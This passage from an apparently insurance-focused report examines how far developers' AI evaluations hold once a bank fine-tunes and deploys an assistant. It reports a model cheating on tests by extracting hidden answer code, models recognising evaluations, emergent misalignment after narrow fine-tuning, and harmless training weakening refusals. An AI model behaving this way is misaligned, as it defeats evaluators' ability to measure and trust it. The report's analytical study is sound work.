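Scoring decisions can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR published all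 three figures and called none of them robust. If it had published only one, readers could not have known that the scoring choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Epoch AI could reproduce developers' GPQA scores because it had the questions and could use the models, but safety tests often need something that ordinary customers cannot get. The evaluator SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological questions turned off. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model set new highs on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. An insurer with a normal account could not check that result because the filters would be on. OpenAI has a good reason not to sell the unfiltered model, so the insurer shouldn't take this restriction as a sign of bad faith.

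Developers have not generally promised to let others repeat their results either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework half marks on this point, because Anthropic promised to publish key materials but did not require third parties to replicate its tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and system cards sometimes didn't name the evaluators who contributed.

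This problem is smaller for the bank than for a government worried about weapons, because measuring how often a model misreads a repayment clause doesn't require an unfiltered version of the model. If the developer published the questions and settings from its hallucination test, the insurer could repeat the test cheaply.

### Evaluators who need the developer's cooperation

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what access an outside evaluator may get, and on what terms. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and written answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed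 no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but it does accept access to the models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Full independence is easiest with open-weight models because the evaluator doesn't need the developer to provide access.

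The terms of outside evaluations vary by project. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Other evaluators work for pay. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that commissions an evaluation controls its terms, and that developers have set very short deadlines. An evaluator with only a week to test a model may find nothing because it ran out of time.

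In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before such a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access when the evaluator finds something worrying. Even with those rights, an evaluator will depend on staff for much of what it learns. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. It said they had violated policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and another believes they were fired for putting safety before the company's interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).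 Whichever account is right, employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

None of these evaluators certifies a model as fit for business use. METR concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion helps a government decide whether the model is dangerous, but the bank's insurer can't use it to estimate the risk of wrong refunds.

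### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models from four families and found that all six distinguished internally between evaluation and real use at some of their layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions, and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one the tester measured.

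Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar misbehaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned possibly being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention it less. In its system card, OpenAI cautions against reading the fall as good news, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

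Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo's explanation. An underwriter who was told only that Apollo found no serious misalignment would put far more trust in the result than Apollo did.

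The bank's assistant could be affected in a more ordinary way, by checking the right product document less often with customers than in tests. Suppose it opens that document before 99.9% of its answers in a test, but before only 99% of its answers to customers. An insurer relying on the test would expect 1,000 answers a year without a source, but there would be 10,000. These studies don't show that this happens in routine work, and there is no obvious reason why a model would treat a mortgage question differently because it comes from a tester. The bank can check whether it does by comparing test conversations with a random sample of real ones, which a developer can't do for it.

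### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Outside evaluations vary so much that an underwriter needs to know how thorough each one was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. Fortune (2026) lists AIUC, which sells AI insurance, among AVERI's funders, and two AIUC employees co-wrote the proposal.

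| Level and duration | What the auditor would check | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | One system, with the auditor's own tests; selected documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, several months | A sample of the developer's tests, which the auditor repeats; staff across departments; whether the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
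| AAL-3, several years | All models, including their internal workings; training runs and major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Up to several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, continuous | The same, plus hardware and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of deception | Up to several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

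An AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the developer says without checking it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, and METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol looks similar. An AAL-2 audit would help an insurer much more because the auditor could catch a developer that had published only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, which could bring the two companies closer to AAL-2, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

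At $600,000, an AAL-1 audit costs too much for one insurer to commission for one bank. But if 1,000 insured companies use the same model, the cost is $600 each, so insurers have good reason to split it. They would need to repeat the audit fairly often. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold, and they warn that an audit of a developer's best-known product may reveal little about its other models. A bank that chose a cheaper model would have to check whether the audit covered it.

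The audits might also ignore the bank's kind of loss. The proposal includes unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users. But when it compares its categories with 300 recorded AI incidents, it leaves out those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. A $500 repayment charge might well be left out too, even when 50,000 customers pay it.

### Pricing a model that outsiders cannot test

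Gallagher Re's argument that insurers cannot meaningfully price a model closed to outside evaluators rests on insurers' uncertainty about losses. Suppose an underwriter thinks the assistant's losses could be anywhere from $200,000 to $2 million a year. The premium has to allow for the higher losses even if the true figure is $300,000. Independent tests could narrow the range and lower the premium without changing the model. If evaluators can't reach the model, the range stays wide. Gallagher Re expects this to raise premiums, narrow cover or both, according to Risk & Insurance.

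Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the broker's example, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Even so, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its evaluation six days after the announcement, which Gallagher Re's Pocock dates to 7 April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. The model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

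*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later, and it finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version had improved on this exercise, since the earlier version's three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The newer version also solved a second exercise that no model had finished before, which is better evidence of progress.

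The institute's work shows that at least one independent evaluator can test a restricted model, but it does much less to help an insurer set a price. The institute tested whether Mythos could attack simulated networks when people directed it to. Those networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. A cyber insurer can learn something from the results about the threat to its customers, but an insurer covering a company that uses Mythos still doesn't know how often the model gives wrong answers.

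Gallagher Re's conclusion is too strong, because insurers can also price from experience. If a vetted company used Mythos for a year and checked a random sample of its work, its insurer could estimate the rate of common errors without access to the model. Restricted access matters most in the first year, before such records exist. It also matters for rare but very large losses, which may not appear in any company's records until it is too late to price for them.

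### The case for relying on developers

An underwriter who ignored developers' results would lose much of the best information available. Developers have the training data, records of real use and results from abandoned versions, and they can run a test thousands of times. Outsiders depend on this knowledge, as METR did when it learned of several incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI disclosed them. METR considered OpenAI's willingness to detect and report the incidents a good sign.

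Developers also have reasons to report their safety results accurately. A company whose safety figures proved false could lose business customers and be sued. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. General laws against deceptive business practices apply to other claims. Some independent checks may not be worth their cost. Even Kalkar and colleagues, who argue for independent verification, accept that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough for low-risk uses.

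These incentives are weaker for the errors that worry the bank's insurer. If the assistant misquotes a repayment charge, the customer blames the bank, and the bank may never find out whether the model, the bank's own fine-tuning or an old document caused the error. SB 53's rule on false statements covers catastrophes, not ordinary hallucinations, and a developer can leave out a disappointing test without saying anything false. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety even though Boeing had a great deal to lose.

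An underwriter can trust an unflattering result more than a flattering one, because developers have little reason to exaggerate their models' faults. A 5% error rate published with the test method is better evidence than a 0% rate published without it.

### Licensing independent verifiers

Several US states now want licensed bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to do this checking. They would test AI systems against set requirements and publish the results. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license these organisations and speed up work on the standards they would use, so that underwriters have to guess less.

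Kalkar and colleagues describe the laws so far. In September 2026 California created a state designation for verifiers, but companies don't have to use a designated verifier. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits for catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot, for up to five verifiers, is closer to what the bank needs because it covers AI systems rather than models. A company that passes can also use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. If the bank qualified, the result might help its insurer defend a claim like the mortgage customer's.

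Many of the objections concern who would do the work. There are few qualified evaluators, and some of them work for developers, so a licensed verifier may share the assumptions of the company it examines. If that company also pays the verifier, the verifier has a conflict of interest despite its government licence. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying verifiers from a common fund instead. They work for organisations that promote or perform AI evaluation, so they might benefit from such a system.

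A licence also can't make up for missing standards. Researchers still disagree about how to test these systems, so lawmakers could give official weight to methods that nobody has validated. Verifiers would need legal rights to information, or they would endorse whatever the developer chose to show them. One federal draft bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection might attract more verifiers, but an insurer that relied on a careless report would have little chance of recovering its loss from the verifier.

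The choice of what to examine may matter most to insurers. Most of the laws and bills focus on developers' models and on catastrophes. A draft that Anthropic circulated would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine deployed systems too. Developers would have to supply the necessary information, and deployers would receive the findings about their own systems. They would also limit each finding to the version and use that the verifier tested, so even a thorough and fully independent report on the developer's model would not apply to the assistant that the bank built from it.

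## What do the developer's results still show after a deployer adapts the model?

The bank has fine-tuned the model on old call transcripts, connected it to product documents and given it a refund tool. It has also written its own instructions for the model and uses it for mortgage work, and the developer may replace the model before the policy ends. Most of these changes leave some of the developer's results valid, but an underwriter who relied on all the results would be relying on tests of a different system.

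Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Adding instructions, documents or tools leaves the weights unchanged. Using the model in a new field or language changes the questions it has to answer, and switching to a new version replaces the model.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on ordinary sets of questions and answers. The models were Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune. Before and after the training, they sent each model 330 requests of kinds that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, a general-purpose set, the share of answers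 graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar set, raised the shares from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.

Both models are obsolete, but the experiment showed that harmless training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. For the bank, those could include the refusal to recommend a loan. Fraud was one of the categories in which the models were consistently vulnerable.

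### New instructions

A system prompt is text that the model reads before every conversation. The bank might use one to tell the assistant to answer only from product documents and never to recommend a loan. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer's results on what the model knows and how well it reads should still hold, but the results on how it behaves may not.

Qi and colleagues used different system prompts in different experiments. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 6, 15 or 18 of the 330 requests (1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%), depending on the prompt. Chance could easily explain the difference between 15 and 18, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference between 6 and 18.

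The bank's instructions could have a similar effect on ordinary answers. If the bank tells the assistant to be brief, it may leave out the warning that a charge depends on the date of the loan. If the bank tells it to settle every query without involving an employee, it may guess. The underwriter can check this easily by sending the same questions with and without the bank's instructions. Since only the instructions differ, they must be the cause of any clear difference in the answers.

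### Added documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model look things up before it answers. This should make the bank's assistant more accurate, as long as the search finds the right page. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open-weight models 1,000 factual questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents, 82% to 92% with a document that contained the answer, and 20% to 33% with a limited amount of useful text among distracting documents.

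These are small models, and the bank's model would probably cope better with distraction. But the experiment shows how little a developer's hallucination rate can reveal about the mortgage answers. The same model can be right nine times in ten or three times in ten, depending on what the search retrieves. The developer's results still show whether the model can find the answer on a page that contains it. Only a test with the bank's own documents and search can show how often the model gets that page rather than last year's version.

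Documents can also affect refusals. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful requests without documents and to 7.9% when the documents it retrieved were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser only partly confirmed this. They put 346 harmful questions to their five models without documents, with a document that contained the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with unrelated documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the document contained the answer, while unrelated documents produced the safest answers. With documents that were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their rate without documents or below it, one stayed slightly above that rate, and one, Qwen-2.5-7B, remained well above it.

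Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that safety tests without documents "do not transfer to RAG deployments". This conclusion seems a little too strong for the bank, because its documents describe repayment charges and are unlikely to supply dangerous answers. Most of the models also behaved normally with harmless documents. But one model in five did not, and the benchmark leaves out specialised advice, the category closest to the bank's business. A short re-test of refusals with the documents connected would be enough to find a large change.

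### Tools that act

If a deployer connects a model to a payment tool, a wrong answer can send money to the wrong account. Suppose 100,000 of the bank's conversations each year involve a refund, and the model picks the wrong account once in 5,000, or 20 times a year. If an employee must approve each refund and catches nine in ten mistakes, the bank makes two wrong payments a year. If the assistant pays without approval, the bank makes all 20. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so the underwriter can't use a test of the model to determine which loss to expect.

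The developer's results on business workflows still give a rough idea of how well the model handles tools. The model's prompt-injection rate is less reliable here, because it depends on the tools and safeguards in the developer's test. The refund tool can also fail in ways that no earlier test could have revealed. For example, if the payment system responds slowly, the assistant may assume the refund has failed and send it again.

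There is little published evidence on this kind of adaptation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several studies of agents that became less safe when they could search for information, including one in which the content of the search results made little difference. But the bank's refund tool moves money, which a search tool doesn't do, so the underwriter will have to rely on trials with the refund tool in a copy of the payment system, where no real money is at risk.

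### Fine-tuning and refusals

Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other adaptation, and their results vary widely. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models using five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

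How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training on these three sets and with 34% to 59% afterwards. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by a few percentage points, although mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. The bank's call transcripts are probably closer to Alpaca than to a mathematics test, since both show someone doing what they are asked, but nobody can be sure without testing the adapted model.

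Compliance also depends partly on chance, because training involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with another seed, compliance typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that one of their models complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. So if the bank retrains its assistant next quarter on the same transcripts, this quarter's test results may not describe the new version.

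Cao and colleagues tested whether these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions. But just before the answer began, it typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. An underwriter therefore shouldn't be reassured that a model can correctly label a request as forbidden, because it may still comply.

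Other experiments conflict with some of these findings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that mathematics training made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, but the same model kept refusing after mathematics training in Cao and colleagues' experiment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. The two largest models, with 8 billion parameters each, stayed about as safe as before. One smaller model became safer, and only the smallest became less safe on average.

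Some apparent safety losses are scoring errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models to answer multiple-choice questions, which then answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. In another study, the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" but didn't recognise the curly apostrophe that one model used, so it counted refusals as compliance and reported a false collapse in safety. An underwriter should read some of the answers before accepting a re-test, whether the result is good or bad.

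The evidence doesn't support a standard allowance for fine-tuning, such as doubling the developer's error rate. Refusals may barely change or largely disappear, and neither the dataset nor the size of the model reliably predicts which. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones developers now sell, so the size of the effect in the bank's model is uncertain.

### Fine-tuned models in medicine, law and finance

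Accuracy matters more to the bank than refusals do, and fine-tuning can also improve or worsen it. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026), who found and corrected the apostrophe error, trained three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data. Across 216 runs using several training methods, the results differed by model. After ordinary fine-tuning on healthcare or financial data, Gemma-2 2B scored 6 to 7 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 2 points higher after the same kind of fine-tuning on legal or financial data. In the models that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by only 3.3 points on average.

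A medical experiment comes closer to the bank's mortgage problem. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which a patient contradicted the evidence, for example by denying alcohol use when blood tests pointed to it. Under this pressure, Qwen3-8B abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, and a version with medical fine-tuning abandoned 50%. The samples are small, about 9 of 33 against 14 of 28, so chance may explain some of the difference. A mortgage customer can apply the same pressure by insisting that a branch employee promised there would be no charge. If the transcripts mostly show employees agreeing with customers, fine-tuning might teach the assistant to give way.

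Medical fine-tuning has no consistent effect on safety across models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from it. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. A label such as "specialised for finance" is therefore no evidence that a model is safer or more accurate.

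### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuned models misbehave on subjects unrelated to their training. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it expressed a willingness to harm people in answer to unrelated questions. The best-known figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, comes from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

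Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report those two figures in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Stopping the training earlier avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs, while the models kept at least 90% of the skill they were being trained in. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of the skill.

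Financial training can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow medical, financial or sports training on questions outside those fields. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it, citing earlier work, as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, though its cause remains contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples appeared to reverse the effect almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the reversal.

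If small details of a dataset decide whether the effect appears, an underwriter can't rule it out from a description of the dataset. Unlike the data in these experiments, the bank's transcripts weren't selected to be harmful. But some will contain false assurances from employees who misremembered a charge, and the experiments don't show how many it would take to change the model's wider behaviour. The bank should remove the false assurances it can find and then test the assistant on subjects other than mortgages.

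### A new field or language

The mix of subjects can distort a developer's average just as the mix of hard and easy questions can, even if the bank leaves the model untouched. Suppose the model errs on 0.1% of general questions and 2% of lending questions, and lending makes up 5% of the developer's test but 80% of the bank's traffic. The overall error rate is each subject's share multiplied by its error rate, added together:

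- Developer's test: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%
- Bank's traffic: 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.80 × 2% = 1.62%

Based on the developer's average, the bank would expect 1,950 errors in a million conversations, but it should expect 16,200. Although the model is the same, the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Insuring AI*, a presentation by Prosiegel, the head of Munich Re's AI underwriting in North America, lists covariate shift as one of two performance risks.

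If the developer publishes the error rate for each subject, the underwriter can correct for the mix of subjects by reweighting, as the second line does. Even with a large test, the corrected rate is only as precise as the developer's results for the subject that matters. If the developer asked 1,000 questions, only 50 of them about lending, and the model got one of those 50 wrong, that result is compatible with a true error rate on lending anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.7%. For the bank, that means between 600 and 85,000 errors a year.

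Reweighting also assumes that the error rate for each subject stays the same, and fine-tuning breaks that assumption. If fine-tuning on the transcripts cuts the error rate for lending questions to 0.5%, the bank's overall rate falls to 0.42%. If it raises the rate to 4%, the overall rate becomes 3.22%. The developer's figures are identical in both cases, so reweighting them cannot show which has happened. The worry is realistic, since Paramkusham found that training on financial data made one model less truthful and another slightly more so. To estimate the adapted model's error rate, the underwriter needs new answers from that model.

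Reweighting can also fail under concept drift, the other risk on Prosiegel's list, in which the right answers change. If the bank raises its early-repayment charge in June, an assistant that still quotes the May figure will be wrong, although neither the model nor the mix of questions has changed. The developer can't test for this because it doesn't know the bank's charges.

The style of the questions can matter as much as the subject. Shen and colleagues compared seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 240 medical cases. On tidy versions of the cases, the models scored similarly, and five of the seven got 39 out of 40 right in a test of clinical priorities. When the researchers added irrelevant detail, the models' scores for extracting the important information differed almost eightfold. Mortgage customers also ramble and leave things out, so a test with neatly worded questions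 may hide differences between models.

There is much less evidence on how a change of language affects a model's safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that medical fine-tuning cut the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. These scores show the effect of fine-tuning on Japanese conversations, but not whether the original models were less safe in Japanese than in English. If a fifth of the bank's customers write in Spanish, the underwriter should treat Spanish lending questions as a separate subject with its own error rate.

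### New versions from the developer

A new version of the model can invalidate every earlier test, including the bank's own. If the developer announces the change and publishes a new system card, the underwriter at least knows that the old results are out of date. Silent changes are harder to deal with, because the underwriter may keep relying on tests of a model the bank no longer uses. This can happen if the developer alters the model or a safeguard without changing the model's name, or if the bank requests whichever version is newest and doesn't record which one it receives.

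Even a change meant only to save money can affect a model's performance. Quantisation, for example, makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision. Shen and colleagues tested a quantised version of Qwen3-32B that matched GPT-5 on tidy cases. When they added irrelevant detail, its score for extracting information fell by 60%. It also seemed unusually steady when patients contradicted the evidence, but the researchers attribute this to how little information it was extracting. The experiment shows that a simple before-and-after test could miss such a change, though it doesn't show that developers make such changes silently.

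The bank can look for unannounced changes to the model by recording the version behind every answer and repeating a fixed set of questions. The set has to be large. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1.62% to 3%. In 200 questions, the expected number of errors rises from about three to six, which could be luck. In 5,000, it rises from 81 to 150, which is very unlikely to be luck. Some of the questions should be as untidy as those real users ask.

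The bank also has to fine-tune each new version, because its earlier training altered the old model's weights. The seed experiments suggest that fine-tuning on the same transcripts may not produce the same behaviour. The bank may also trust a more capable version with bigger jobs, such as larger refunds. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so that length could grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

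All the companies that use a model may receive an update on the same day, so the test results behind hundreds of an insurer's policies could become outdated at once. Whether a deployer must report new versions to the insurer depends on the terms of its policy.

### When the adapted system is safer

Adaptation can also make a model less risky. A general-purpose model has to handle questions about chemistry, politics and medicine, but the bank can have its assistant decline anything unrelated to the bank's accounts and mortgages. The bank can also set limits in ordinary software. If the refund tool can send money only to the account that paid the fee, the assistant can't refund the wrong account, whatever the model does. It might still refund a fee that the customer owed, so the bank would also need a limit on amounts.

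Filters can also help. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a small model, trained to detect breaches of financial rules, that scored 87.7 on credit violations and lending fraud, compared with 75.8 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a general model many times its size. The training did not reduce the small model's general safety performance, though filters built for general safety still scored higher on that measure. A filter like this might stop the assistant from recommending an unsuitable loan, but it would not detect an out-of-date repayment charge.

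Careful training can avoid some of the losses described above. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow written safety policies in law, finance and medicine. The model became safer in all three fields and kept its original score of 42.0 on FinanceBench, a test of financial questions, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 35.3. Adding examples of refusals to the training data is less dependable. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Alpaca training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and adding 500 such examples lowered it only to 19.7%. In Paramkusham's experiment, mixing in safety data increased compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average.

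Developers that keep their weights private can control fine-tuning on their own platforms. In 2023 OpenAI screened customers' training data and let them adjust only the number of passes through it. Screening should catch a customer who uploads openly harmful material, but it can't do much about data like Alpaca, which contains nothing to reject. Testing the model after fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues recommended, would be more useful to an insurer, and a developer could easily do it there. But the developer would be testing the model without the bank's documents or refund tool.

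Once an underwriter has seen safeguards like these work in the assistant, it should give the bank credit for them. The bank will do most of the testing. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing safety losses, describes the company that fine-tuned the model as best placed to measure those losses. The bank also has the documents, the refund tool and the customers' questions. The table lists what the bank would have to retest after each kind of change.

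| Adaptation | Developer's results that probably still hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Knowledge, reading and reasoning | Refusals, guessing and omitted warnings, with the bank's instructions in place |
| Added documents | Ability to read a page that contains the answer | Error rate with the bank's documents and search; a short check of refusals |
| Tools that act | General skill with tools | Wrong, repeated and manipulated refunds, with the bank's own tool and limits |
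| Fine-tuning | A rough idea of capability at most | Accuracy, refusals and behaviour on unrelated subjects, after every training run |
| New field or language | Error rates by subject and language, if the developer tested enough questions in each | Error rates for the bank's main subjects and languages, with realistic questions |
| New version from the developer | None, until the bank confirms them on the new version | All of the above, after repeating any fine-tuning |

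## How do insurers test the system that is actually deployed?

An underwriter has to know what the bank's assistant does before deciding how to test it, so an application for cover starts with questions. Testing comes next and should continue until renewal, because the assistant will keep changing.

### The first questions

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers add questions about the AI agent to their usual ones about revenue, sector and customers. They would ask whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its work is, and whether it works alone or with other agents. The bank's assistant works without other agents on a narrow range of subjects, which is reassuring, but it deals with the public and sends refunds itself.

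The underwriter would also ask about human oversight. Requiring an employee's approval does little if the employee approves everything, so Trout and colleagues want to know how often staff overrule the system. If the bank required approval, an employee who caught nine in ten of the assistant's 20 wrong refunds a year would reject about 18. If the records showed no rejections all year, the approval step probably caught nothing. That wouldn't be surprising, since one employee checking 100,000 refunds a year would have to check about 400 every working day. The broker Lockton warns that insurers may underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

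Trout and colleagues would also check whether the staff responsible for AI risk know safeguards such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The bank's assistant has all three, so the underwriter would ask whether anyone at the bank had noticed the problem and what the bank had done to compensate, such as setting a low refund limit.

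Finally, the underwriter would ask for the version history, the results of pre-release tests, and logs of incidents and near misses. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommends logging the text an agent receives, the pages it retrieves, the tools it uses and the approvals it obtains. AIUC advises against relying on the reasoning a model displays, because it may not match the steps the model took. If the bank logged the retrieved pages, it could tell whether a wrong repayment charge came from an outdated document.

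### Why a cyber questionnaire is not enough

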